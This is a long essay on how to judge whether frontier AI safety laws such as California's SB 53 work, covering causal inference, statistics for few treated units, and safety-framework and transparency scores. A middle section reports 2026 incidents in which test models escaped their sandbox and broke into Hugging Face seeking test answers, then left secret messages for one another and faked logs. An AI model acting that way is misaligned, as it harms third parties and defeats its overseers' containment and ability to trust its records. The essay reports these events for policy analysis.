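# Evaluating frontier AI rules when few developers and jurisdictions exist

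## The question and what a causal answer requires

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. For several years governments relied mainly on these companies' promises about how they would test their models and guard against severe harm. Since 2025 binding rules have begun to replace those promises, first in the European Union and California, then in New York and Illinois. The rules differ, so comparing them might show which ones work.

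In the United States, this hope is expressed by calling the states "laboratories of democracy". *Technology Federalism* (Kohler 2025) applies the phrase to state AI laws in general. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report by Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, applies it to frontier AI. The report compares state bills with international regimes and concludes that the states are trying a variety of approaches from which Congress could learn. Its main evidence is that the strictest bills failed while milder ones, closer to what the industry already did, became law. This shows what can get through a legislature, which a state could learn before any of the laws took effect, but not how a law affects a company afterward.

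The image of states as laboratories comes from Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in a 1932 U.S. Supreme Court dissent that a single state may try new experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". The case, New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann, concerned a 1925 Oklahoma law that required a license to make and sell ice. The majority struck it down. The ice company's lawyers had argued that conditions in the industry had noticeably improved since the law passed, and that most of the improvement was due to it. They may have been right, but ice makers also faced new competition from electric refrigerators, whose average price fell from $425 in 1925 to $245 in 1931, according to Brandeis's footnotes, so service might have improved without any law. To find out, someone would have had to compare Oklahoma with a neighboring state that did not license ice makers.

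That would have been a reasonable test. The same footnotes list 217 Oklahoma plants making ice for sale, and 4,110 ice-making establishments nationwide. Ice was expensive to ship relative to its value and melted on the way, so Oklahoma's licensing had little effect on ice sold in Kansas. In frontier AI, by contrast, a handful of firms each sell nearly the same model everywhere. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues in *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) that training a model takes months and cannot be divided by state, so one state's training rule reaches all the others. His objection is constitutional, but the same fact also complicates measuring the rule's effect, since it may leave no unaffected state for comparison.

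### The rules and the firms they reach

Five regimes recur in these comparisons. Developers may sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with developers, and no statute compels them to take part. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit severe risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is close to the California law but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315, approved in 2026, adds compulsory third-party evaluation.

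Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies fall under SB 53, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. CSIS counted two. The strictest duties in SB 53 depend on annual revenue above $500 million and on a model trained with at least 10^26 operations, a measure of computing effort. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above that line, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. CSIS's count is probably low. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) points out that the law also covers a developer that has only begun training such a model, which a list of models on the market wouldn't show. The Brookings estimate also has a weakness, because the same article states that no model had yet crossed the threshold.

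The EU sets its main threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, which covers about fifteen more of the models that Epoch tracks. Kodama and Chen name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the code's safety chapter; Meta declined to sign. Slightly more companies have made voluntary commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twenty companies that promised to publish a safety framework and twelve that have done so. The population is very small by any of these counts.

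### What it means for a rule to have an effect

Statisticians define a causal effect using potential outcomes. Each unit that a rule might cover, such as a developer, a state or a model release, has one outcome if the rule applies, Y(1), and one if it does not, Y(0). The effect of the rule on that unit is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named the fundamental problem of causal inference. For a developer under a rule, Y(0) is the counterfactual, what would have happened to that developer over the same period without the rule.

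Comparing one developer before and after a rule does not solve this problem. Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the example of a man who has a headache, takes an aspirin and feels better. He has not observed both outcomes for the same unit, because the man before the pill and the man after it are two different units, and the headache might have gone away by itself. The before-and-after comparison works only if nothing else would have changed. Holland allows that people rely on such stability all the time, for instance when they flick a light switch and credit the switch with the light. It is a poor assumption about an AI company over a year in which its models, revenue and rivals have all changed.

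Holland's other solution is to estimate an average effect instead of the effect on a single unit, using other units to stand in for the missing outcome. Difference-in-differences is the most common way to do this for laws. Suppose a rule covers some developers but not others, and the outcome is the average number of dangerous-capability tests a developer runs in a year. The numbers are invented.

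| | Year before the rule | Year after the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers under the rule | 20 | 32 | +12 |
| Developers not under the rule | 12 | 18 | +6 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | +6 |

The covered developers added 12 tests, but the others added 6 with no rule. If the covered group would also have added 6 without the rule, its counterfactual is 26 and the effect is 32 − 26 = 6. The estimate depends on that condition, which is called the parallel trends assumption. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) stresses that the assumption allows the groups to start at different levels, as 20 and 12 do here, but rules out different trends for reasons unrelated to the rule.

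### Six conditions

This kind of comparison supports a causal conclusion about an AI rule only if six conditions hold, and any of them can fail without changing the table.

1. The treatment is one definable thing. Ding's example of an ill-defined treatment is a lower body mass index, because diet, exercise and surgery all lower it and do quite different things to a patient. Suppose the invented rule combines a duty to publish with a duty to hire auditors, and that the audits add 7 tests while the paperwork costs 1. The estimate of 6 is right for the package. A state that copied only the publishing duty would lose a test.

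2. Someone can observe the outcome. Suppose the covered developers really ran 26 tests before the rule but disclosed only 20, and afterward ran 32 and disclosed them all. Their testing rose by 6, the same as everyone else's. The rule changed what they published and had no effect on how much they tested.

3. There are enough units to tell an effect from chance. If the rule covers two developers, and one of them happens to launch a biology model that needs 12 extra tests, the average for the pair rises by 6, which is the entire apparent effect. Among 200 developers the same accident would move the average by 0.06. Roth and colleagues warn that the usual margins of error assume many treated and many untreated groups, and can mislead when there are few.

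4. The rule does not alter the comparison units. Say the uncovered developers would have added 1 test on their own and added 5 more because customers had come to expect what the covered firms did. The true effect on the covered firms is then 11, and the comparison gives 6. Had the others matched the covered firms completely, both rows would show +12 and the estimate would be zero, for a rule that had changed the whole industry.

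5. Its timing can be separated from other changes. A shock that moves both groups equally drops out in the subtraction, which is the method's great merit. A shock that moves one group more does not. If a new government contract led the covered developers alone to add 4 tests that year, the rule caused 2 of the 6. Early movers cause trouble too: if the covered firms had already added 4 tests when the bill was signed, the starting figure without the rule was 16 and the true effect is 10. Economists assume this away under the label "no anticipation". Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, observe that the label is misleading, since a future treatment can never affect the past. The real worry is that firms react to the decision to adopt a policy, and that decision has a date of its own.

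6. Adoption does not depend on how the units were going to behave. Suppose legislators asked the covered developers for their plans, heard "32 tests", and wrote the rule to match. Its effect is zero and the table still shows 6. Ding simulates an extreme case with 500 patients and a treatment that lowers the outcome by about half a point on average. A "perfect doctor", who knows in advance whom the treatment will help, gives it only to them, and the treated patients end up 2.17 points ahead of the untreated. A doctor who tosses a coin gets −0.55, close to the truth.

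Arguably, no study's data satisfy all six conditions, and economists learn from such studies anyway. Roth and colleagues' running example is the expansion of Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people on low incomes, which states adopted in different years. Its effects are much easier to evaluate than those of frontier AI rules because surveys can count the insured, there are fifty states, and a resident of one state gains little from an expansion in another. When parallel trends are in doubt, newer methods give a range instead of a single answer, for example by assuming that the groups drifted apart no more after the policy than they ever had before it. A study can therefore still be informative when a condition fails, depending on how badly it fails and whether any data put a limit on the error. Such data are scarce when a law is a year old and covers fewer than ten firms.

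### Compliance, conduct and harm

People who ask whether a rule "works" may want to know whether firms comply with it, whether it changed what they do, or whether it reduced harm. A rule can easily do one of these without doing the others.

Judging whether a developer complied with a rule requires a standard and some evidence of what the developer did, but no counterfactual. Even so, compliance can be hard to establish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. This matters for SB 53 because the law requires developers, among other things, to follow their own frameworks.

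Suppose the invented rule had required 25 tests. Every covered developer would have complied, on average with 7 tests to spare. On average, they would also have met this standard without the rule, because the counterfactual was 26 tests. If the rule had required 40, the typical developer would have broken it, but it would still have raised testing by 6. Real cases may look more like the first. Brookings describes much of SB 53 as codifying practices that the major companies already claimed to follow, and reports that Anthropic, in endorsing the bill, said its requirements largely matched what the company already did. Companies could comply fully with such a law even if it had no effect.

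A law can have an effect even when nothing visibly changes, because it can preserve a practice that firms would otherwise have dropped. If competition would have pushed testing down from 20 to 14, a law that keeps it at 20 has an effect of 6. A single firm's record looks the same whether the law kept testing at 20 or testing would have stayed there anyway.

The number of tests a developer runs is an even less direct measure of harm. A developer that runs 32 tests and ignores the results may reduce harm less than one that runs 20 and acts on every result. SB 53 targets catastrophes that kill more than fifty people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage, and these do not happen often enough to provide annual figures for the table.

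## Measuring safety when disasters are rare and conduct is hidden

A rule for frontier AI could change what developers publish, what they do internally, how often something goes wrong, and how much harm results. Legislators care most about the harm, but there is less evidence about each of these effects than about the one before it.

| Level | Example | How outsiders find out |
|---|---|---|
| Published text | A safety framework promises tests for help with biological weapons | They download it |
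| Internal conduct | Staff run the tests and delay a release because of the results | The developer tells them or lets them in |
| Incidents | A model under test breaks into another company's systems | Someone notices, traces the cause and reports it |
| Harm | An AI-assisted attack kills more than fifty people | Everyone hears of it, but it may not happen for decades |

Most research so far falls near the top of the table. It relies on proxy outcomes, which researchers can measure in place of harm, because disasters are too rare to measure safety by counting them.

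### Why counting disasters does not work

Suppose that eight developers work under a rule for two years and none of them causes a catastrophe. This gives n = 16 developer-years without an event. If catastrophes happen at random, at an average rate of r per developer-year, the chance of seeing none is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

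For 16 developer-years, the bound is 3/16, or about 19% a year. Two years without a catastrophe therefore cannot rule out a rate that would, on average, produce three catastrophes among the eight developers in that time. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 300 developer-years, or more than 37 years without a catastrophe at any of the eight.

Showing that a rule reduces the rate is harder still. Suppose a developer without the rule has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the rule halves it. The usual formula for the number of developer-years each group must supply is

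n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.005. The value z₁ = 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm, and z₂ = 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80%. The required sample is 7.85 × 0.014875 / 0.000025, or roughly 4,700 developer-years in each group. With eight developers per group, the study would take more than 580 years, and about 70 catastrophes would occur during that time.

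Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that developer-years are independent and carry the same risk. Developers use similar methods, so one flaw can appear at several companies at once, and models change so fast that a disaster-free 2025 is weak evidence of safety in 2027.

Common events require much less data, which is partly why nuclear and aviation regulators study precursor events. If a rule cut serious incidents from one per developer per year to one every two years, a similar formula gives about 47 developer-years per group, which eight developers per group would supply in six years. Such a study would be feasible if there were sixteen frontier developers and someone could count the incidents.

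### What the frameworks promise

The text of safety frameworks is much easier to measure than rare disasters or hidden conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion could range from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment, and firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A framework combining the best passage on each criterion from all twelve would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

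A high score means that a document describes a process, but the process may be a bad one. A company earns credit for defining a danger threshold even if it sets the threshold too high to detect any danger. The score also doesn't show whether anyone follows the document. xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the report in which developers usually give them. A company with careful staff and a terse framework would score badly. Scoring also takes judgment. The researchers reviewed one another's scores and published their reasoning for all 780, which helps, but SaferAI had contributed to the framework of G42, the company that came third.

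Such scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its framework, which the company replaced in February 2026. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute studied such revisions by collecting the public versions of the same twelve developers' frameworks and whatever each developer had published to explain a revision, such as a changelog or announcement. Seven developers had issued more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, covering 710 commitments, and looked for material changes, meaning changes to a commitment's scope, its threshold, how binding the commitment is, who must act, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a result. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn of each change.

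Eight of the twelve revisions came with a published account of the changes, while xAI published none for its four. The eight revisions contained 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 118 of them, and counting only these as undisclosed gives the lenient rate of 30%. For another 134, the accounts gave the general subject but left out the substance or direction of the change. Including these gives the strict rate of 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%). For example, Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates research, illustrated by a doubling of 2020–2024 rates. The next version replaced the figure and dates with "historical rates", while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

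Across all twelve pairs, Zhu counted 306 changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75%, the commitment became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. By the strict standard, developers did not disclose 70% of these weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The 75% excludes 173 entirely new commitments, and including them lowers the share to 48%. Counting changes is not enough to determine whether a framework that loosens old commitments and adds new ones is weaker overall.

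One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first pass of coding under Zhu's written rules, and Zhu then decided 244 of the 710 rows individually. Three more runs of the same model agreed closely with each other about which changes were material, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92 to 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They agreed less with Zhu's own decisions about disclosure. Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, had fresh copies of the model recode them blind, and then moved 84 changes from silent to partly announced. This lowers the lenient rate but does not change the strict rate.

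Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty commitments. They matched the final codes on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent with an alpha of only 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that researchers usually want for even a tentative conclusion. Nearly all the disagreement was over whether changes were announced or partly announced, so it affects the 64% more than the 30%. The effect seems small, since the two models produced strict rates of 52% and 55% on this sample, against 58% under Zhu's codes. A larger weakness is that Zhu was the only human coder. All the models also came from one of the companies under study, and that company's two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes.

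The study bears directly on SB 53, which since January 2026 has required large developers to publish a justification within thirty days of materially modifying a framework. The strict rate was 60% across the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% across the five completed after. Zhu draws no causal conclusion from so few revisions, and the company-level data support that caution. Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later group and OpenAI only in the earlier one. Of the two companies in both groups, Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67% and Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

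The law might also have no effect on this measure because a developer can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring such a list. Even a perfect list would show only how the promises had changed, and a developer could announce every revision to its testing policy without running any of the tests.

### What the indices score

Developers choose how much outsiders can learn about the tests themselves. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the least reproducible. Researchers reporting a standard image-recognition result release the code, the model and the test set. But when developers report that outside testers found no dangerous help with biological weapons from a model, they usually publish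 a few sentences and withhold the protocol, sometimes for good reason, since the protocol itself may be dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 with a technical report, a risk assessment and independent evaluations. That is about as open as the industry gets, yet key sections of the risk report were redacted.

Two indices try to compare companies anyway. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on whether they disclose each of 100 items, such as the energy used in a training run and the names of outside risk evaluators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

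Some of this fall is real, since Meta's score dropped by 29 points and some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. But the researchers had also rewritten the list of items, added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and gathered the evidence themselves for six companies. Companies that prepare their own transparency reports score considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect how much effort companies put into reporting. The rise from 37 to 58 the year before had a similar cause, because in 2024 companies began to submit reports containing information they had never made public. Comparing these averages before and after a law would therefore mix changes in the companies' behavior with changes in how the index was compiled.

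The index is also a poor measure of safety at a single moment, because a company gets the point for disclosing a risk evaluation whether the results are reassuring or alarming. Signatories of the EU code of practice scored slightly higher than other companies, but this may be because more open companies are more likely to sign.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to grading conduct. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The evidence came from public documents and a voluntary company survey. Each expert decided how to weigh the indicators, and the institute published only the average grades. The grades are therefore informed opinions about the visible part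 of each company's conduct. They can also differ from the framework scores. Google DeepMind is well ahead of Meta here but one point behind it in SaferAI's ranking.

OpenAI led the Future of Life Institute's index in risk assessment, partly because it runs a broad range of tests. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, and within weeks, models in one of OpenAI's tests had broken into another company's systems. The break-in shows that public evidence may cover little of a company's conduct. It does not prove the grade wrong, since a developer that runs more hacking tests gives its models more chances to escape.

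### The intrusions of 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had done it. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the usual safety filters and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's network until they reached a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected the attack to its test.

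SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that an official from that office said at a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, go through the definition piece by piece. The law lists four kinds of incident, and three of them require actual harm such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring. It applies only outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Every part has to hold at once:

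- **Deception.** The models got past their restrictions, but the facts public in July did not show whether they had tried to hide it. They may just have used every available means to solve the task.
- **The evaluation exception.** KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exception probably does not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking inside a controlled environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company.
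- **Catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest part to meet, they argue. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, a long way from the mass casualties the law has in mind.

The evidence of deception grew stronger when an investigation by METR and Redwood Research later found that agents inside OpenAI had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Someone applying the definition in September might therefore have reached a different answer from someone applying it in July, but a developer has only fifteen days to report. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires conclusions that only an investigation could supply, even though a report is meant to start one. OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

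The best-known AI safety incident of the year may therefore be missing from the official figures, which would make the law's effects harder to measure. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so their figures could miss similar cases. The incidents that do qualify will be hard to analyze. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and California will publish only an anonymized, aggregated annual summary, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. A total of five incidents could mean one at each of five developers or five at the same one. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, also requires the summary to leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

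### When reports rise and incidents fall

Better reporting would bring a different problem. The number of recorded incidents is a product:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share reported

Suppose that developers have 20 incidents a year, detect half of them and report a fifth of those, so the public record contains 2. A new law requiring monitoring and reporting then cuts incidents to 12 a year. It also leads developers to detect three-quarters of them and report two-thirds of those, so the record now contains 6. Recorded incidents have tripled even though actual incidents have fallen by 40%. If a group of developers outside the law stayed at 2 recorded incidents throughout, a difference-in-differences estimate would show the law adding 4 incidents a year, when it actually prevented 8.

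The 2026 cases show how much the incident record depends on detection and disclosure. In July, KQED pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed any failure to contain a model, and that silence from the others did not mean they had had none. Within weeks, Meta disclosed that its models, too, had gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's systems. Reuters then linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a sudden increase in late summer. More capable models may well have caused part of that increase, but companies and reporters were also looking harder after the first case, and disclosure dates alone don't show how much each contributed.

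Limited access restricts what even thorough investigators can learn. METR and Redwood could examine only the eighteen days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report describes the models' actions in detail, including an estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack, but covers the company's actions in much less detail.

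A legislature may even have wanted more reports. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, and urges California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. By that standard, a year with no reports would be disappointing. The national record may shift again because a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, told an official in October 2026 to set up incident reporting, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

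Reporting duties can also reduce the number of reported incidents without making developers safer. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have an incentive to weaken or skip risk assessments if their duty to report depends on the findings and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessments. A developer that ran fewer hacking tests and read its logs less closely would report fewer incidents, and in the state's annual summary it would look the same as one that had become safer.

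## Statistical methods for very few treated jurisdictions or firms

Even with an accurate count of the tests each developer runs, a gap of 6 tests between covered and uncovered developers could be due to chance. Researchers usually judge this with a standard error, which estimates how far a result would typically stray by chance. They call an estimated effect significant at the 5% level when it is more than about two standard errors from zero. This threshold is supposed to limit the risk of a false alarm to 5%, but the risk can exceed 80% when a rule covers only one developer or jurisdiction.

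### Why ordinary standard errors fail

The simplest comparison is between the average of N₁ treated units and the average of N₀ untreated ones. The variance of the difference, which is the square of its true standard error, is

V = σ₁²/N₁ + σ₀²/N₀

where σ₁² and σ₀² measure how much individual units vary within each group. Researchers do not know σ₁², so they estimate it from how far the treated units lie from their own average. A single treated unit is its own average. The distance is zero, and the first term disappears from the estimate. With 100 untreated units and equal variation in both groups, the true variance is 1.01σ² but the estimate is about 0.01σ², so the standard error comes out ten times too small.

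Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) simulated this case in *Inference with few treated units*. They generated data with no treatment effect and always 100 untreated units, then counted how often a standard test at the 5% level found an effect anyway.

| Treated units | False alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 16% |
| 5 | 15% |

More data on each unit does not make up for having few units. A researcher with records of 10,000 tests at one developer would know that developer's average almost exactly. But a delayed launch or a new head of safety would shift all the test results together, and the researcher could not tell from one developer how large such shifts usually are. Splitting the record into months or model releases does not help, because all the observations still come from the same developer.

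Economists usually correct for shocks that affect a whole group at once by using cluster-robust standard errors, but these rely on the same distances from the average and fail in the same way. *Randomization Inference for Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters* (MacKinnon and Webb, 2020) reports false alarm rates above 80% with one treated group. In its simulations with 40 groups of unequal size, the rate was still at least 8.5% when eight groups were treated. The paper also tests the wild cluster bootstrap, a popular alternative that simulates new datasets by randomly flipping the signs of each group's errors. With very few treated groups, one version almost never finds an effect and the other finds one far too often.

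Newer estimators have the same problem. The Callaway and Sant'Anna method handles laws that start at different times, as California's and New York's do. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (Karim, MacKinnon and colleagues, 2026) tested it on US earnings data by pretending that a law had taken effect in randomly chosen states. With one early and one late adopter, the usual versions found an effect of these imaginary laws 30% to 40% of the time. The jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with each state left out in turn, cut this to between 9% and 16%. But the jackknife can fail when there are few units. If only one state has no law, for example, leaving it out leaves nothing to compare the others with.

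### Learning about chance from untreated groups

If the treated units cannot show how large chance differences are, perhaps the untreated ones can. This is the idea of Conley and Taber, in *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes*. In its simplest form, the method has four steps:

1. Compute the ordinary difference-in-differences estimate.
2. For each untreated group, compute how far its own change over the period departs from the average change of all the untreated groups. The policy did not cause these departures, so they show what chance can do.
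3. Find the range that holds, say, the middle 90% of them.
4. Assume that chance affected the treated group in the same way, and subtract that range from the estimate.

One example concerns state scholarships for students with good grades. The estimated effect was about 0.08, and 90% of the chance errors in the estimate lay between −0.11 and 0.09. The true effect therefore plausibly lies between 0.08 − 0.09 = −0.01 and 0.08 + 0.11 = 0.19, a range that includes zero.

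The method does not require the errors to follow a bell curve, and it allows a group's errors to persist from year to year. But it assumes that there are many untreated groups and that the treated group has the same spread of chance differences as they do. With only three untreated jurisdictions, the range from the lowest chance difference to the highest would contain a fourth draw from the same distribution only half the time. With eleven untreated developers, it would do so 83% of the time, which is still too low for a reliable 90% range.

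With a single comparison unit, there is no spread across units to measure. Conley and Taber mention Card and Krueger's well-known study of New Jersey's minimum wage, which used only eastern Pennsylvania for comparison, and suggest adding more states as a check. Someone comparing the EU with the UK has the same problem but no similar jurisdictions to add.

### Randomization inference and the limit on p-values

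Randomization inference, which R. A. Fisher proposed in 1935 for experiments, can work with fewer comparison units. The researcher assumes that the rule had no effect on any unit, so every outcome would have been the same whichever unit had been under the rule. The researcher can then move the label "treated" to another unit, estimate the effect again, and repeat this for every possible assignment. The p-value is the share of all assignments, including the real one, that give an estimate at least as far from zero as the real one.

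In this invented example, only one of four jurisdictions, A, has a rule. Each jurisdiction's estimate is its change in tests per developer minus the average change in the other three.

| Jurisdiction | Change in tests | Estimate if it were the treated one |
|---|---|---|
| A (has the rule) | +12 | +10.0 |
| B | +5 | +0.7 |
| C | +2 | −3.3 |
| D | −1 | −7.3 |

A's estimate is the furthest from zero of the four, so the p-value is 1/4, or 0.25. It would still be 0.25 if A had added 1,200 tests instead of 12. With k treated units among J, the p-value cannot be lower than one divided by the number of ways to choose k from J, which is 1/J when only one unit is treated.

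| Total units | Treated units | Possible assignments | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 0.083 |
| 12 | 2 | 66 | 0.015 |
| 23 | 2 | 253 | 0.004 |

A test of a rule that applies to one developer among twelve therefore cannot give a significant result at the 5% level, however well the rule works. Alvarez and colleagues put the minimum at about twenty comparison units when one unit is treated. Having two treated developers seems to solve the problem, as does using a test like Zhu's on framework revisions, which has 56 possible assignments and can therefore give a p-value as low as 0.018.

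These figures assume that every assignment was equally likely. MacKinnon and Webb advise using everything known about how treatment was assigned, so if only certain units could have been treated, the hypothetical assignments should include only those units. If only the five largest of the twelve developers could ever have been under the rule, there are 10 possible pairs, not 66, and the smallest p-value is 0.10. Laws like SB 53 cover every developer above a threshold. Given the threshold, the actual assignment is the only one possible, so the p-value is always 1. A researcher can still shuffle the labels among all twelve developers, but must then argue that large and small developers would have behaved alike without the law.

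Where the assumption is reasonable, the method can correct a serious mistake. MacKinnon and Webb re-examined data on American laws that restricted sales of the birth control pill. Illinois and Colorado repealed theirs in 1961, yet women there seemed 12.5 percentage points less likely to have used the pill by 1965. The estimate was 5.4 ordinary cluster-robust standard errors from zero, which would normally be overwhelming evidence. Two forms of randomization inference, using all 1,081 possible pairs among 47 states, gave p-values of 0.063 and 0.056, and one bootstrap gave 0.55.

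Even a low p-value is evidence only against the claim that the rule affected nobody. Alvarez and colleagues point out that the test might also detect a rule that makes outcomes more variable without changing their average.

### Unequal and connected developers

Conley and Taber's method and randomization inference both work poorly when the treated units are unusually large or small, and frontier developers range from Google to companies with a few products. In MacKinnon and Webb's simulations, where groups had between 32 and 246 observations, tests based on the estimated effect gave too many false positives when the treated groups were small and too few when they were large, because averages over fewer observations vary more.

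For AI developers, the direction of the error would depend on the outcome being measured. The share of releases with a published risk report probably varies less from year to year at a developer with many releases. The number of tests probably varies more at a large developer, so a researcher could mistake an ordinary change in Google's number for the effect of a law.

Economists have proposed several repairs:

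- **Rescaling.** Ferman and Pinto estimate from the untreated groups how variance depends on size, for instance as A + B/size, and then stretch or shrink each untreated group's departure to fit the treated group's size. This needs many untreated groups, since the researcher has to estimate A and B.
- **Comparing t-statistics.** MacKinnon and Webb divide each estimate by its standard error before ranking it. With two or more treated groups, this usually prevents excess false alarms, but it makes real effects harder to detect. It remains unreliable with one.
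- **Stating a limit.** Hagemann's method requires the researcher to say how many times more variable the treated unit could be than the steadiest untreated one. It works with few groups, provided each contains many observations, and can show how large that ratio must be before a finding disappears.
- **Flipping signs.** If several units are treated, a researcher can estimate an effect for each and see whether they point the same way more consistently than coin flips would. This allows the treated units to vary more than the others, but according to Alvarez and colleagues it takes at least six of them to reach the 5% level.

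Sign flipping might seem to suit SB 53, which may cover about that many companies. But it assumes that chance affects each company independently, and frontier developers compete for the same customers and researchers. Ferman (2020), in *Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Units and Spatial Correlation*, shows what such links do to Conley and Taber's method. If the errors of two treated units have correlation ρ and each has variance σ², their average has variance

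σ²(1 + ρ)/2

while the method assumes σ²/2. At ρ = 0.6, the true spread is 26% wider than the researcher thinks. Ferman's safest remedy is to assume the worst case, in which the treated units move in perfect step. In a group of twelve with two treated developers, this would leave only ten chance departures to compare the result with, in place of 66 pairs. The smallest credible p-value would then be close to 0.1 again.

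### Synthetic control

These methods take the comparison group as given. Synthetic control instead builds one to resemble the treated unit. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, explains that when the units are a few large entities such as states, a combination of them often makes a better comparison than any single one. The researcher gives each untreated unit a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to one, and chooses the weights so that the weighted average tracks the treated unit as closely as possible before the rule. The estimated effect in a later year is the treated unit's outcome minus that weighted average:

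effect = Y₁ − (w₂Y₂ + w₃Y₃ + … )

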